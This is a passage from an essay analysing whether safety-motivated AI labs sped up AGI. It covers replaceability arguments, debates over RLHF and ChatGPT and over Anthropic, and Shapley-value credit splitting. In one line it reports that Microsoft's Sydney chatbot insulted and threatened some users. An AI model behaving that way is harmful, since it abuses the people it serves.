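| Character.AI | 2021 | GPT-3 | Opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT |
| Mistral | 2023 | GPT-4 | Roughly matched the original ChatGPT's model in December 2023, a year later |
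| xAI | 2023 | GPT-4 | Released its first chatbot in November 2023 and was close to the best labs by early 2025 |

Most of these companies followed OpenAI. AI21 is the best test of whether somebody else would have scaled up language models, because its founders started it in Israel before any GPT model existed. They had money and expertise in language, but released a very large model only after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 what one could do.

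Character.AI is the exception, and it matters for judging how much difference ChatGPT made. Its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, offered the public a chatbot before OpenAI did. It attracted a devoted but far smaller audience than ChatGPT's, and it specialised in invented characters rather than general help. So people outside the safety-motivated labs were clearly trying to bring chatbots to the public, though it's less clear that they would have set off the same rush of investment.

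Mistral and xAI caught up quickly once they knew what to build, so it's fairly likely that somebody would have filled a gap among the leading labs in 2023. Their example is much weaker evidence about 2015, when no one had shown that being a leading lab was worthwhile. Both companies also drew people from the labs that the baseline removes. One of Mistral's three founders came from DeepMind, and xAI's first team included people from DeepMind and OpenAI.

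xAI is a poor example of a lab with other motives anyway. Musk had already helped found OpenAI because he feared AI, and he presented xAI as a safer way to build AGI. Someone who removes safety-motivated founders from history and then names Musk as the person who would have stepped in has brought back one of the people they removed.

DeepSeek, which the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in China in 2023, is a better example. Liang wanted to build AGI, showed no sign of being motivated by fear when he started the company, and already had about 10,000 advanced GPUs from his fund. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that reasons at length before answering, roughly four months after OpenAI first released one. So a founder can believe in AGI and be willing to fund it without fearing it. But DeepSeek, too, started after ChatGPT was released, and it became famous for matching a kind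 of model that OpenAI had introduced.

### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

In early 2023, Christiano and Habryka argued online about whether RLHF had sped up AI. Christiano began by claiming that RLHF made little difference to AI companies' profits, because simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that other people would increasingly have adopted it anyway. Habryka was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment.

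The disagreement was over how much RLHF added to ChatGPT, who else would have used RLHF, and how much sooner AGI would come because of ChatGPT.

Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI tuned the earlier one on examples, including answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and the later one with RLHF. He thought the later model's improvement was real but modest, and that a ChatGPT trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The underlying model had also become much stronger since GPT-3. Others in the discussion thought people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was free and had a convenient chat window.

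Habryka replied that RLHF gives developers much finer control over, for example, whether a chatbot makes offensive remarks, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He thought the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in February 2023 settled the matter. Sydney insulted and threatened some users, and Habryka judged it too unruly to be a viable product. But the claim that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF was an outsider's guess. Sydney also attracted enormous attention, so a badly behaved chatbot might still have convinced investors and competitors that the technology was important.

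*What just happened?* agrees with Habryka and adds a result from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained with RLHF before ChatGPT. Human raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The essay treats the larger model as one that OpenAI had already tuned on examples, which would make the result strong evidence for RLHF. OpenAI's wording suggests that it was ordinary GPT-3. If so, the evidence is weaker, because InstructGPT was trained on examples as well as with RLHF.

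### Who would have built ChatGPT instead?

Christiano named John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, as a likely substitute. Christiano thought Schulman had turned to language models because GPT-3 did so well, and would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good" without the earlier RLHF research.

Habryka considered Schulman weak evidence because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He thought RLHF teams at organisations without close ties to Christiano and other alignment researchers would have been better evidence. He guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

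The history of ChatGPT gives Habryka's point some support. Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author was Dario Amodei. By 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a language model search the web. *What just happened?* recalls Schulman presenting this as alignment research, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to the essay's author as "WebGPT minus the Web", since WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF. In 2024 Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment.

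Other candidates have the same problem. Habryka excluded Anthropic, the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had also trained a chatbot with human feedback, Sparrow, which it announced in September 2022. But one of Sparrow's senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on RLHF with Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI. *What just happened?* argues more generally that the main people who might have built ChatGPT instead were also alignment researchers, who also justified their work by saying that someone else would do it.

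It is easy to mistakenly choose a substitute from the group being removed, because the people best placed to do a piece of work are usually those already working on something similar. This mistake can greatly change the estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that five teams each had an independent 40% chance of building something like ChatGPT within a year. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If four of the teams are made up of safety-motivated researchers and the baseline removes all such researchers, only one team remains, and the chance falls to 40%.

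Whether Schulman is a legitimate substitute depends on who is removed from the counterfactual. If the question is what difference Christiano's own decision to work on RLHF made, Schulman stays in the baseline with all his actual motives, and Christiano may rightly count him as a substitute. If the question is what difference alignment researchers made together, Schulman is removed too. Christiano was defending a line of research and Habryka was accusing a community, so they disagreed partly about whom to remove.

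Removing only the fear of AGI is harder, because Schulman and his skills remain, and we have to ask whether he would have chosen the same projects without that fear. Christiano describes him as someone who liked reinforcement learning and useful products, which suggests he would have. But the alignment argument for WebGPT helped recruit some of his colleagues, so his team might have been smaller.

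People outside the group might have been slower or used another method. Habryka stressed how long nobody else had built a comparable system after GPT-3. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. Christiano thought that if RLHF had not caught on, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well, not that nobody had tried it. Character.AI is some evidence for this view, since its chatbots appeared to get much of their personality from instructions and from training on role-play, but the company may also have used RLHF.

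### From $10 billion to a few weeks

How much ChatGPT's $10 billion, Habryka's figure, speeds up AGI depends on the total investment it adds to. Habryka guessed that AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft. Habryka thought this total might vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products might account for half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the part that depends on products.

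Christiano had objected that if people credited every important event in AI with so much investment, the effects would add up to far more than the total. But once it was clear how broadly Habryka was counting, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2% to 5%. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would come one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT.

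Habryka expected 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, so each dollar mattered perhaps three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between the companies much fiercer. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, so the upper part of Habryka's range must come from the chance of fiercer competition.

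Another participant thought the investment figures were much too high. If a large technology company spent $50 billion on AI in a year, a third of it on salaries averaging $300,000, it would employ about 55,000 people on AI, a large share of its workforce. This participant guessed that the major companies together would spend about $50 billion. If that were the total, ChatGPT's $10 billion would be an increase of 20%. Scaling up Christiano's estimate in proportion gives 8 to 10 weeks, which is within Habryka's range even without the multiplier.

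However, making both corrections in full would count the same adjustment twice. Habryka's multiplier accounts for spending within the $200 billion to $500 billion that had little to do with AGI, which was much of it. A smaller total that leaves out most of that spending has already made this adjustment.

Christiano thought that without ChatGPT, people would have noticed by GPT-4's release at the latest how good language models had become. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the investment that followed ChatGPT made progress 25% faster, the head-start formula implies that those 15 weeks brought AGI forward by 15 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 3 weeks. If it doubled the pace, they brought AGI forward by 7.5 weeks. Christiano's range therefore fits a moderate surge that GPT-4 would have set off anyway. Habryka's range requires either that GPT-4 would have been a poor replacement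 for ChatGPT or that the fiercer competition had a lasting effect.

GPT-4 is a fair replacement for ChatGPT only if the counterfactual removes ChatGPT's release but keeps OpenAI and its research, because OpenAI also made GPT-4. Neither estimate therefore measures how much safety-motivated labs sped up AGI, and Habryka and Christiano both thought other work had larger effects. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment more than ChatGPT had. Christiano thought the strongest case against safety-motivated researchers concerned their part in training large language models, not RLHF.

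Here too, it is hard to find substitutes outside the group. Christiano noted that neither the Google researchers who invented the transformer nor Alec Radford's original GPT had any connection to alignment. But Amodei led the push from that model to GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on safety grounds. If the founders had not shared his fears, Radford and Sutskever might well have continued to GPT-2, but it is less certain that either would have argued for spending so much on GPT-3.

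### Campos and Karnofsky on Anthropic

Campos and Karnofsky disagreed in mid-2023 about what a world without Anthropic would look like. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had listed a successful and careful AI lab among the things that could greatly reduce the risks of AI. Campos objected that such a lab makes its competitors hurry. Karnofsky agreed that it does but expected the effect to be small, because in a field with many companies, all of them would be under pressure whatever any one company did.

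Campos denied that there were many companies, since no one else had released models as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Google had not been a serious competitor in the seven months since ChatGPT. Without Anthropic, Campos argued, OpenAI could have waited longer to improve on ChatGPT, and then to add features to GPT-4. Campos was also suspicious of the general argument that others would have done it anyway, because it tends to assume too much certainty. For example, another strong competitor may attract more companies by showing investors that it is possible to compete with the leader.

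Campos made the estimate, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic had brought AGI forward by "3-5 months", mostly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released sooner. He also guessed that competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to add two significant features.

Karnofsky replied that it is a big leap from a product arriving some months early to AGI arriving equally early. Suppose OpenAI had released ChatGPT later but GPT-4 on the same date. Research would have continued in the meantime, and the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. Investment might also depend more on how capable the best public model is than on how long people have been excited about AI, in which case GPT-4 would have attracted much the same money either way. A later ChatGPT would also have delayed governments' interest in regulating AI, so the early release may have led to some earlier slowing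 of AI as well as earlier investment.

Campos thought the months gained on the product were, if anything, a minimum for how much sooner AGI would arrive, because earlier AI speeds up AI research and brings in talent and money sooner. Karnofsky answered that all of this would almost certainly have happened at some point before AGI. Moving it all three months earlier would bring AGI forward by at most three months.

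Karnofsky has the stronger argument on this point. If better AI speeds up further progress, a field that is three months ahead will move faster than its counterpart, but the counterpart will reach the same speed three months later, so the lead stays at three months. The lead shrinks if both have to wait for the same chips. If the investment resulting from a head start of 3 to 5 months makes progress 25% faster, the earlier formula gives only about 0.6 to 1 month.

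But Anthropic also went on competing, which could affect the date of AGI apart from any early releases. Suppose AGI arrives seven years after the comparison begins, and Anthropic's presence makes the field 5% faster throughout. The field would then make as much progress in those seven years as it would in 7.35 years without Anthropic, so AGI would come about four months earlier. That is within Campos's range, even if ChatGPT was not released early. A lasting effect like this supports his estimate better than the reason he gave.

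The 5% slowdown lasts only while Anthropic's place stays empty. If another company takes it after two years and competes just as hard, the field loses 5% of its pace for those two years, a delay of little more than a month. The delay therefore depends on how soon another company would have filled the place, which seems to differ between 2021 and 2023. Similarly, Karnofsky worried a good deal in mid-2022 about a careful lab speeding things up, but after ChatGPT he thought one more competitor would make much less difference.

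Jaan Tallinn, who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, has defended those investments with a related baseline that keeps the founders and changes the funders. Tallinn argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded several other companies founded by former OpenAI employees. Unlike Christiano's substitute, these investors come from outside the group that worries about AI. But the best-known of those other companies raised funds after ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about what investors would have funded in 2021. Even if Tallinn's argument is right, it covers only his money and doesn't show that anyone would have replaced the seven founders.

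### Whether people who took AGI seriously were rare

The disputes about RLHF and Anthropic both depend on how many people outside the safety community were ready to do this kind of work. A LessWrong exchange in July 2026 dealt with that question directly. It was about whether people recruited into AI safety by friends would end up speeding up AI. Nikola Jurkovic, who has organised AI safety reading groups for students, had encouraged readers to ask smart friends to switch to the field.

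One participant argued that the safety community helped create the AGI labs because, until recently, most machine learning researchers didn't take AGI seriously. The community did a fairly small share of all the work that made AI more capable, but a much larger share of the work by people who expected AGI. By 2026 many researchers expected AGI, so a new recruit from the safety community should speed up its development much less than one did in 2015 or 2021.

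A critic objected that founding companies is part of advancing AI. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for a huge proportion of the past decade's progress, so if their founding counts, the safety community's share of the work was large by any measure. The critic also argued that many of the new believers merely follow what has become respectable, whereas people who think for themselves about advanced AI work out what should come next and often then build it. The critic thought that most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI still didn't take superintelligence or self-improving AI seriously. Anthropic's staff did, which in the critic's view helped the company come from far behind to catch up with its rivals and arguably overtake them.

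Some evidence suggests that believers used to be rare even inside the leading labs. *What just happened?* describes a 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team in which the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that AGI might be about six years away. The essay records a personal impression that almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic, apart from Shane Legg. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the table, where most of the companies began building large language models after OpenAI had demonstrated the approach.

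It is harder to tell whether the shortage has ended. The number of well-funded labs suggests that many people can now fill an existing role, such as running a company that trains large models. But the critic's claim is about people who see the next step before it is popular, so counting labs can't test it. Anthropic's rise is consistent with the claim, but the company also had unusually experienced founders and a lot of money. A better test would be whether the next important change in how labs build AI comes from people who never worried about AI.

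Even if plenty of people could replace a lab that closed in 2026, many of them may have become interested in AGI because of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In a baseline that removes OpenAI in 2015, they would never have seen those models, and some would still be working on something else.

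## Carrying replaceability over from career choice to labs

Much of the thinking about replaceability comes from career advice. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers that do good, promoted the idea in its early years and apologised in 2015 for oversimplifying it. The original question was whether to take a job that already exists and that others want. An engineer joining a large AI company faces roughly that question, but someone founding an AI company doesn't.

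### From the surgeon to the apology

Someone who becomes a surgeon and performs 100 life-saving operations adds fewer than 100 to the number of lives saved, because somebody else would probably have taken the job otherwise and saved many of the same patients. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that this was one of the organisation's key ideas when it started.

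Todd's master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), calls the comparison between a worker and their replacement the Simple Analysis. That analysis is incomplete because the replacement leaves another job empty, somebody else fills that one, and so on down a chain. Todd's Sophisticated Analysis counts every step in this chain.

The chain of replacements can matter a lot. Suppose three AI labs each have one post, filled by people who add 10, 8 and 6 units of progress, and the next person in line would add 4. If the best of them leaves the field and everyone else moves up a place, the top lab loses only 2 units. But the other two labs also lose 2 each, so the field loses 6.

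The philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder, used the simple version in an academic paper, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week at a charity. If her replacement would save nine, Sophie saves only one extra life a week. Later in the paper, he assumes that only half the benefit of a charity job would happen without the person who takes it. At that rate, Sophie would save five extra lives a week.

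MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. Sophie could work for a petrochemical company and donate much of her pay. If she refused, another engineer would take the job, and MacAskill sees no reason to think that Sophie would cause more carbon emissions than that engineer. He concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex, but says that this doesn't affect the philosophical point. The added complexity would still affect any estimate of the size of the harm.

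80,000 Hours made a similar case for bankers who give away half their income. Its piece *The replaceability effect* argues that so many people want top banking jobs that turning one down changes little, but it also warns that "there is still a harm".

Some readers dropped that warning. In a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd complained that people used replaceability to claim that their net direct impact in a harmful career was zero, and insisted that 80,000 Hours had "never said this". But the 2015 post admits that the organisation had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

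The post describes two misuses of replaceability. Some people ignored the harm their job would do because someone else would do it anyway, but as Todd puts it, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". Others dismissed good jobs for the same reason, and Todd feared that this had put people off working at valuable organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. Both groups treated an impact that was smaller than it looked as if it were almost nothing.

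Todd still thinks it is right to distinguish what a worker does directly from the difference they make. The mistake was to assume that the difference must be small, when finding out how large it is usually takes detailed research.

80,000 Hours now applies this lesson to AI in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). It says the argument that harmful work at an AI company makes no real difference because so many people apply "isn't that strong". The person who gets the offer is probably better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful, and high pay and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent. 80,000 Hours also sees a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would do it.

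80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest here. Its largest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. But that connection would give 80,000 Hours a reason to excuse work at AI companies, so it doesn't explain why the organisation rejects a convenient excuse for such work.

### What has to be true

A worker makes almost no difference only if four things hold:

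- The number of posts is fixed, so hiring one person means not hiring another.
- Other candidates are waiting who would do the job about as well.
- The employer would hire one of them, without a long delay.
- The candidate who misses out does nothing relevant elsewhere.

Suppose an engineer joins an AI lab and adds 10 units of progress. If the engineer had left the field instead, there is a 75% chance that the lab would have hired someone who adds 8 units. The lab would then have gained 0.75 × 8 = 6 units on average without the engineer, so the engineer's decision to join adds 4 units on average.

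But when the engineer takes the post, the other candidate still needs a job. If that person now has a 50% chance of adding 8 units at a rival lab, this returns 0.75 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units. Taking the job therefore adds 7 units to the field. In general, if the worker adds *a*, the replacement would add *b*, *p* is the chance of a replacement and *q* is the chance that the replacement otherwise does equally useful work at a rival:

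progress that depends on the worker = *a* − *p*(1 − *q*)*b*

| Assumption about the replacement | Progress that depends on the engineer |
|---|---|
| Certain to take the post, equally good, and otherwise outside AI | 0 units |
| Certain to take the post, adds 8, and otherwise outside AI | 2 units |
| 75% likely to take the post, adds 8, and otherwise outside AI | 4 units |
| 75% likely to take the post, adds 8, and otherwise has a 50% chance of joining a rival | 7 units |

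These numbers are invented, but anyone who says that the engineer makes no difference has to defend the top row.

The bottom row also needs defending, because it counts all 8 of the displaced candidate's units at the rival, which assumes the rival would otherwise have left the post empty. If the rival would have hired someone who adds 6, and that person then leaves AI, the displaced candidate improves the rival's output by only 2. The amount returned falls from 3 units to 0.75, and 4.75 units depend on the engineer. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes such a chain among charities, where each displaced candidate goes on to replace someone less skilled. One good applicant can therefore improve several organisations or, in this case, speed up several labs.

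The engineer's own alternative also matters. Turning down the job would have slowed the field much less if the engineer had joined a rival lab instead of leaving AI.

The number of posts is rarely fixed either. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, argues that entering an industry can change how many jobs it has, by an amount that depends on supply and demand. In the standard model, an extra person willing to work pushes pay down slightly. Employers then create some jobs, and some other workers leave. Let *d* be the percentage by which employers expand hiring when pay falls by 1%, and *s* the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls. One more equally able worker then raises total employment by

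*d* / (*d* + *s*)

If the number of jobs is fixed, *d* is zero and an extra worker adds no jobs. If *d* and *s* are both 1, an extra worker adds half a job. If the skill is so rare that pay hardly changes the number of people who have it, *s* is small. With *s* at 0.25 and *d* at 1, an extra worker adds 0.8 of a job.

Pay suggests that AI labs are closer to the last case. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. A company would have little reason to pay so much if it had many almost equally good candidates. High pay does attract more applicants, but many of them may not be able to do the job.

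### An employee

An ordinary engineer at a large lab comes closest to meeting the four conditions. The post exists, the lab is recruiting, and other qualified people have applied. Even so, once the replacement was less than perfect, the engineer in the example was responsible for between 2 and 7 of the 10 units.

People often defend taking jobs that make AI more capable by arguing that one more researcher adds little to progress. This argument is easy to confuse with replaceability. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, eleven experts discuss whether people worried about AI should take such jobs. One notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers and AGI were ten years away, that person would bring it forward by about 15 hours. If only 600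 of them did relevant work, the figure would be about six days.

This calculation shows that one person's contribution is small even if nobody would have replaced them. Replaceability would reduce the 15 hours further. The 1/6,000 argument depends entirely on being one person among thousands, and the same expert warns that it doesn't apply to "big actors, like significant labs or funders".

The experts also disagree about how much individuals vary. One thinks a single engineer or researcher usually has little effect. Another says that top researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress". Both could be right if most employees are near the average and a few are far above it, in which case those few would be much harder to replace.

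### A research leader

Labs always have someone to promote when a research leader leaves, so the post rarely stays empty for long. But the successor may choose different projects, which affects everyone on the team.

Suppose a leader directs 100 researchers who would each add 10 units a year, or 1,000 in total. A leader with good judgment picks projects that raise the total by 20%, while the next candidate would pick projects that raise it by 5%. The difference is 150 units a year, or 15 times what one researcher adds. The next candidate may be just as hard-working and nearly as respected, but small differences in judgment add up across a large team.

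Another leader in Dario Amodei's post at OpenAI might not have planned to use 10,000 GPUs on one language model. If that person had divided the chips among ten respectable projects, OpenAI would have filled the post without replacing what Amodei did in it.

Amodei's departure is also evidence on the other side, since it suggests that research leaders are easier to replace once a lab has chosen a direction that works. OpenAI lost seven people to Anthropic's founding, including some of its most senior researchers, and still released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within about two years. But they left after GPT-3, when they had already helped show what scaling could do. They also started a competitor, which may have made OpenAI hurry, so we can't infer how OpenAI would have done if they had left AI altogether.

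### A funder

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 raises a different problem for replaceability. The same amount from another donor would have been an equally good replacement, since it would have bought as much computing. But an organisation can usually spend both donations, so one donor's money need not displace another's.

The engineer's formula works here if *a* and *b* are both $30 million. Suppose there was a 60% chance that another donor would have given OpenAI the same amount, and a 50% chance that this donor, no longer needed, spent the money on similar research elsewhere. The grant then added $30 million − 0.6 × 0.5 × $30 million = $21 million to the field. That is about 0.25% of the $8.5 billion that technology giants spent on AI deals in 2015. The grant probably mattered more than this percentage suggests, because OpenAI aimed its spending at AGI and most of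 those companies didn't. It was still small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested two years later.

The grant may have had a larger effect through people. Open Philanthropy's support could have made OpenAI seem like a respectable employer to people in effective altruism. In a 2023 online discussion, one participant guessed that people with such motives had brought AGI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, and thought the money's effect was tiny by comparison. The participant didn't think the grant was why most of them were there. If it was the reason for one in twenty, and they all contributed equally, the grant brought AGI forward by between nine days and eight weeks. The total is a guess and the one-in-twenty share is invented, but the example shows why counting only dollars could miss most of a funder's influence.

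The board seat that came with the grant is much closer to a fixed post. If the funder's representative hadn't taken it, it might have gone to someone less concerned about AI risk, or to no one. So the grant could have made a small difference to OpenAI's budget and a large one to its board, and the two effects need separate estimates.

Karnofsky later said in an interview that OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks than the company he guessed would otherwise have been doing similar work. This defends OpenAI by comparing it with a lab under other founders. Refusing the grant wouldn't have removed OpenAI, so the right comparison for judging the grant is instead an OpenAI with somewhat less money and a different board.

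### A founder

MacAskill's argument about Sophie applies to an engineer at an existing petrochemical company, which would otherwise hire the next-best candidate. It gives no reason to think that founding a new petrochemical company would leave emissions unchanged, because no employer is looking to fill the founder's role. Somebody else may start a similar company, but they must first have the idea, then raise the money and persuade people to join.

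A founder also creates posts for others, but these add less to the field than the size of the new lab suggests, because many of its staff would have worked on AI anyway. In the labour market model, a new post raises total employment by *s* / (*d* + *s*). With the earlier values of *s* = 0.25 and *d* = 1, each new post adds only 0.2 of a job, and the other 0.8 comes from other employers. So when talent is scarce, an extra worker adds much more than an extra vacancy. New posts add more over time, as higher pay persuades students to enter the field.

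The stronger reasons why founders differ involve their effect on other companies. A new lab can attract investors who would have put their money somewhere else entirely. If it succeeds, it shows that the technology can make money, as ChatGPT did, and much more investment may follow. One of the anonymous experts tells people not to make AI companies look "super profitable and fundable", because others will then start their own.

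Competitors also respond to what a lab does. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes a critic's complaint that OpenAI's push for scale led Google and others to copy and compete with it. Google's "code red" supports this for the period after ChatGPT. The effect isn't automatic, though. 80,000 Hours points out that companies also compete for limited chips, staff and investment, so one lab's growth can leave less for the rest.

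An invented example shows how much the response matters. A new lab adds 100 units of progress a year and provokes its rivals into adding another 100. Without its founder, there is a 60% chance that someone else would have started a lab that adds 80 units and provokes the same response. The progress that depends on the founder is

(100 + 100) − 0.6 × (80 + 100) = 92 units

Counting only the two labs' own work gives 100 − 0.6 × 80 = 52 units. If the chance of a replacement were 40%, the full answer would be 128 units, more than the lab itself produced. The engineer's formula can never give more than the engineer's own 10 units.

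Founders who fear AGI often add that they will behave better than whoever would have taken their place. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, whereas OpenAI was ahead of its competitors with GPT-3. OpenAI's founders may have released it more carefully than others would have, but the comparison with Schindler weakens their case on speed.

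### Where the argument holds

The replaceability argument is strongest for a lab that enters a crowded, well-funded field late. By then, investors already know that AI can make money and the leading labs are racing, so a new company does little to attract more investment or make its rivals speed up. Most of its staff and chips would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

Suppose such a company adds 50 units of progress a year to a field that produces 5,000, but the same people and chips would have produced 40 of those units at other labs. The company's net contribution is then 10 units a year, and without the company the field would need about 3.7 more days to make five years' worth of progress.

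The same company would have mattered far more in a field with almost no other labs. Suppose the total were 500 units a year and, without the company, other labs would have produced only 20 of its 50. The total would then fall by 30 units a year, and five years' worth of progress would take nearly four months longer.

One of the anonymous experts makes a related exception for small labs, whose basic work on AI capabilities is probably fine as long as they stay behind the state of the art. The exception no longer covers a late entrant that overtakes the leaders or finds a much cheaper method that everyone copies, and founders usually tell investors that they intend to do that. Relying on this defence is therefore risky before a company has a record, but more reasonable afterwards if the company never stood out.

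### Signs of misuse

Some people who say "someone else would have done it" have good evidence, and others are making an excuse. These signs suggest the second:

- They name no substitute, or can't say when the substitute would have started and who would have paid.
- They begin with "probably" and end with no effect at all.
- They show that one person's share of the work was small, then conclude that somebody would have replaced it.
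- They describe a founder as exceptional when raising money and as easily replaced when answering critics.
- They would gain from believing the argument.

Carlsmith, who thinks AI could destroy humanity's future, shows how easily the last problem arises. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else might build it anyway. But he warns that the same reasoning can be a bad justification, for example when people who just want to join in use it.

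Uneven discounting is harder to spot. A lab's defenders might discount its harm because others would have built the same models, but still give it full credit for its safety work. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. If there was a 90% chance that another company would have filled Anthropic's place, we also need to ask how likely that company was to write such a policy.

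The discounts needn't be equal. MacAskill's case for taking a lucrative job depends on the replacement doing the same work but donating much less. Similarly, other founders might have built the same models without doing the same safety work. But a defender of the labs then has to explain why people who cared so much less about AGI would have been just as determined to build it.

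## Dividing responsibility among several labs

People who defend one lab often argue that another would have done the same work. For example, Google DeepMind might have done what OpenAI did, and OpenAI might have done what Anthropic did. Each of these defences can be correct even if the three safety-motivated labs together brought AGI much closer, because the effects of removing labs one at a time need not add up to the effect of removing them all.

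### Why separate effects don't add up

A lab's marginal effect is how much later AGI would come if we removed that lab and kept all the others. The joint effect of several labs is how much later AGI would come if we removed them all. In this invented case, three equally capable labs largely duplicate one another's work:

| Safety-motivated labs in the world | How much sooner AGI comes than with none |
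|---|---|
| Any one | 18 months |
| Any two | 22 months |
| All three | 24 months |

Perhaps one lab is enough to show investors that large models work, and the others only add some competition. Suppose three labs together sped up AGI by 24 months, and any two of them would have sped it up by 22. Each lab then has a marginal effect of 24 − 22 = 2 months. Adding up the three marginal effects gives 6 months, which misses three quarters of the joint effect, because whichever lab we remove, the other two would still have caused most of the speedup.

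Adding marginal effects can also give too large a total. A lab might have two co-founders, one who knows how to train large models and one who can raise the money. Suppose neither could start it alone, and nobody would replace either of them. If the lab brings AGI forward by 24 months, each founder has a marginal effect of 24 months. The two effects add up to 48 months, twice what the founders achieved together.

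Real labs can duplicate each other's work and depend on each other at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI alone would have brought AGI forward by 12 months, the two labs together brought it forward by 16, and Anthropic could not have existed without OpenAI. Removing Anthropic would reduce the acceleration by 4 months, and removing OpenAI in 2015 would reduce it by all 16. The two reductions add up to 20 months because both include Anthropic's 4.

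Evaluating Habryka's wish for a world without any of the three labs requires estimating their joint effect as a group. Campos's estimate that Anthropic sped up AGI by three to five months is the marginal effect of one lab, with OpenAI and DeepMind still in place. Someone could accept Campos's figure and also believe that the three labs together brought AGI forward by several years.

### The Shapley value

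In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint effect into shares that add up to the total. Under this rule, the labs hypothetically join the world one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever it adds when it joins. A lab's share is its average credit over every possible order of joining.

Three labs can join in six orders, and each lab comes first in two of them, second in two and third in two. In the invented case, a lab adds 18 months if it comes first, 22 − 18 = 4 months if it comes second and 24 − 22 = 2 months if it comes third. Its share is therefore

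(2 × 18 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 6 = 8 months

The three shares add up to 24 months. The two co-founders get 12 months each, because each adds nothing when joining first and 24 months when joining second.

For *n* labs in general, let *v*(*S*) be the acceleration that a set of labs *S* would cause without the rest, and let *s* be the number of labs in that set. The share of lab *i* is the sum, over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, of

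[*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)]

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the labs in *S* join before *i*. The second is what *i* adds by joining them.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the joint effect, interchangeable contributors must get equal shares, and a contributor that never adds anything must get nothing. When two separate effects are combined, each contributor's share of the total must be the sum of its shares of the two effects.

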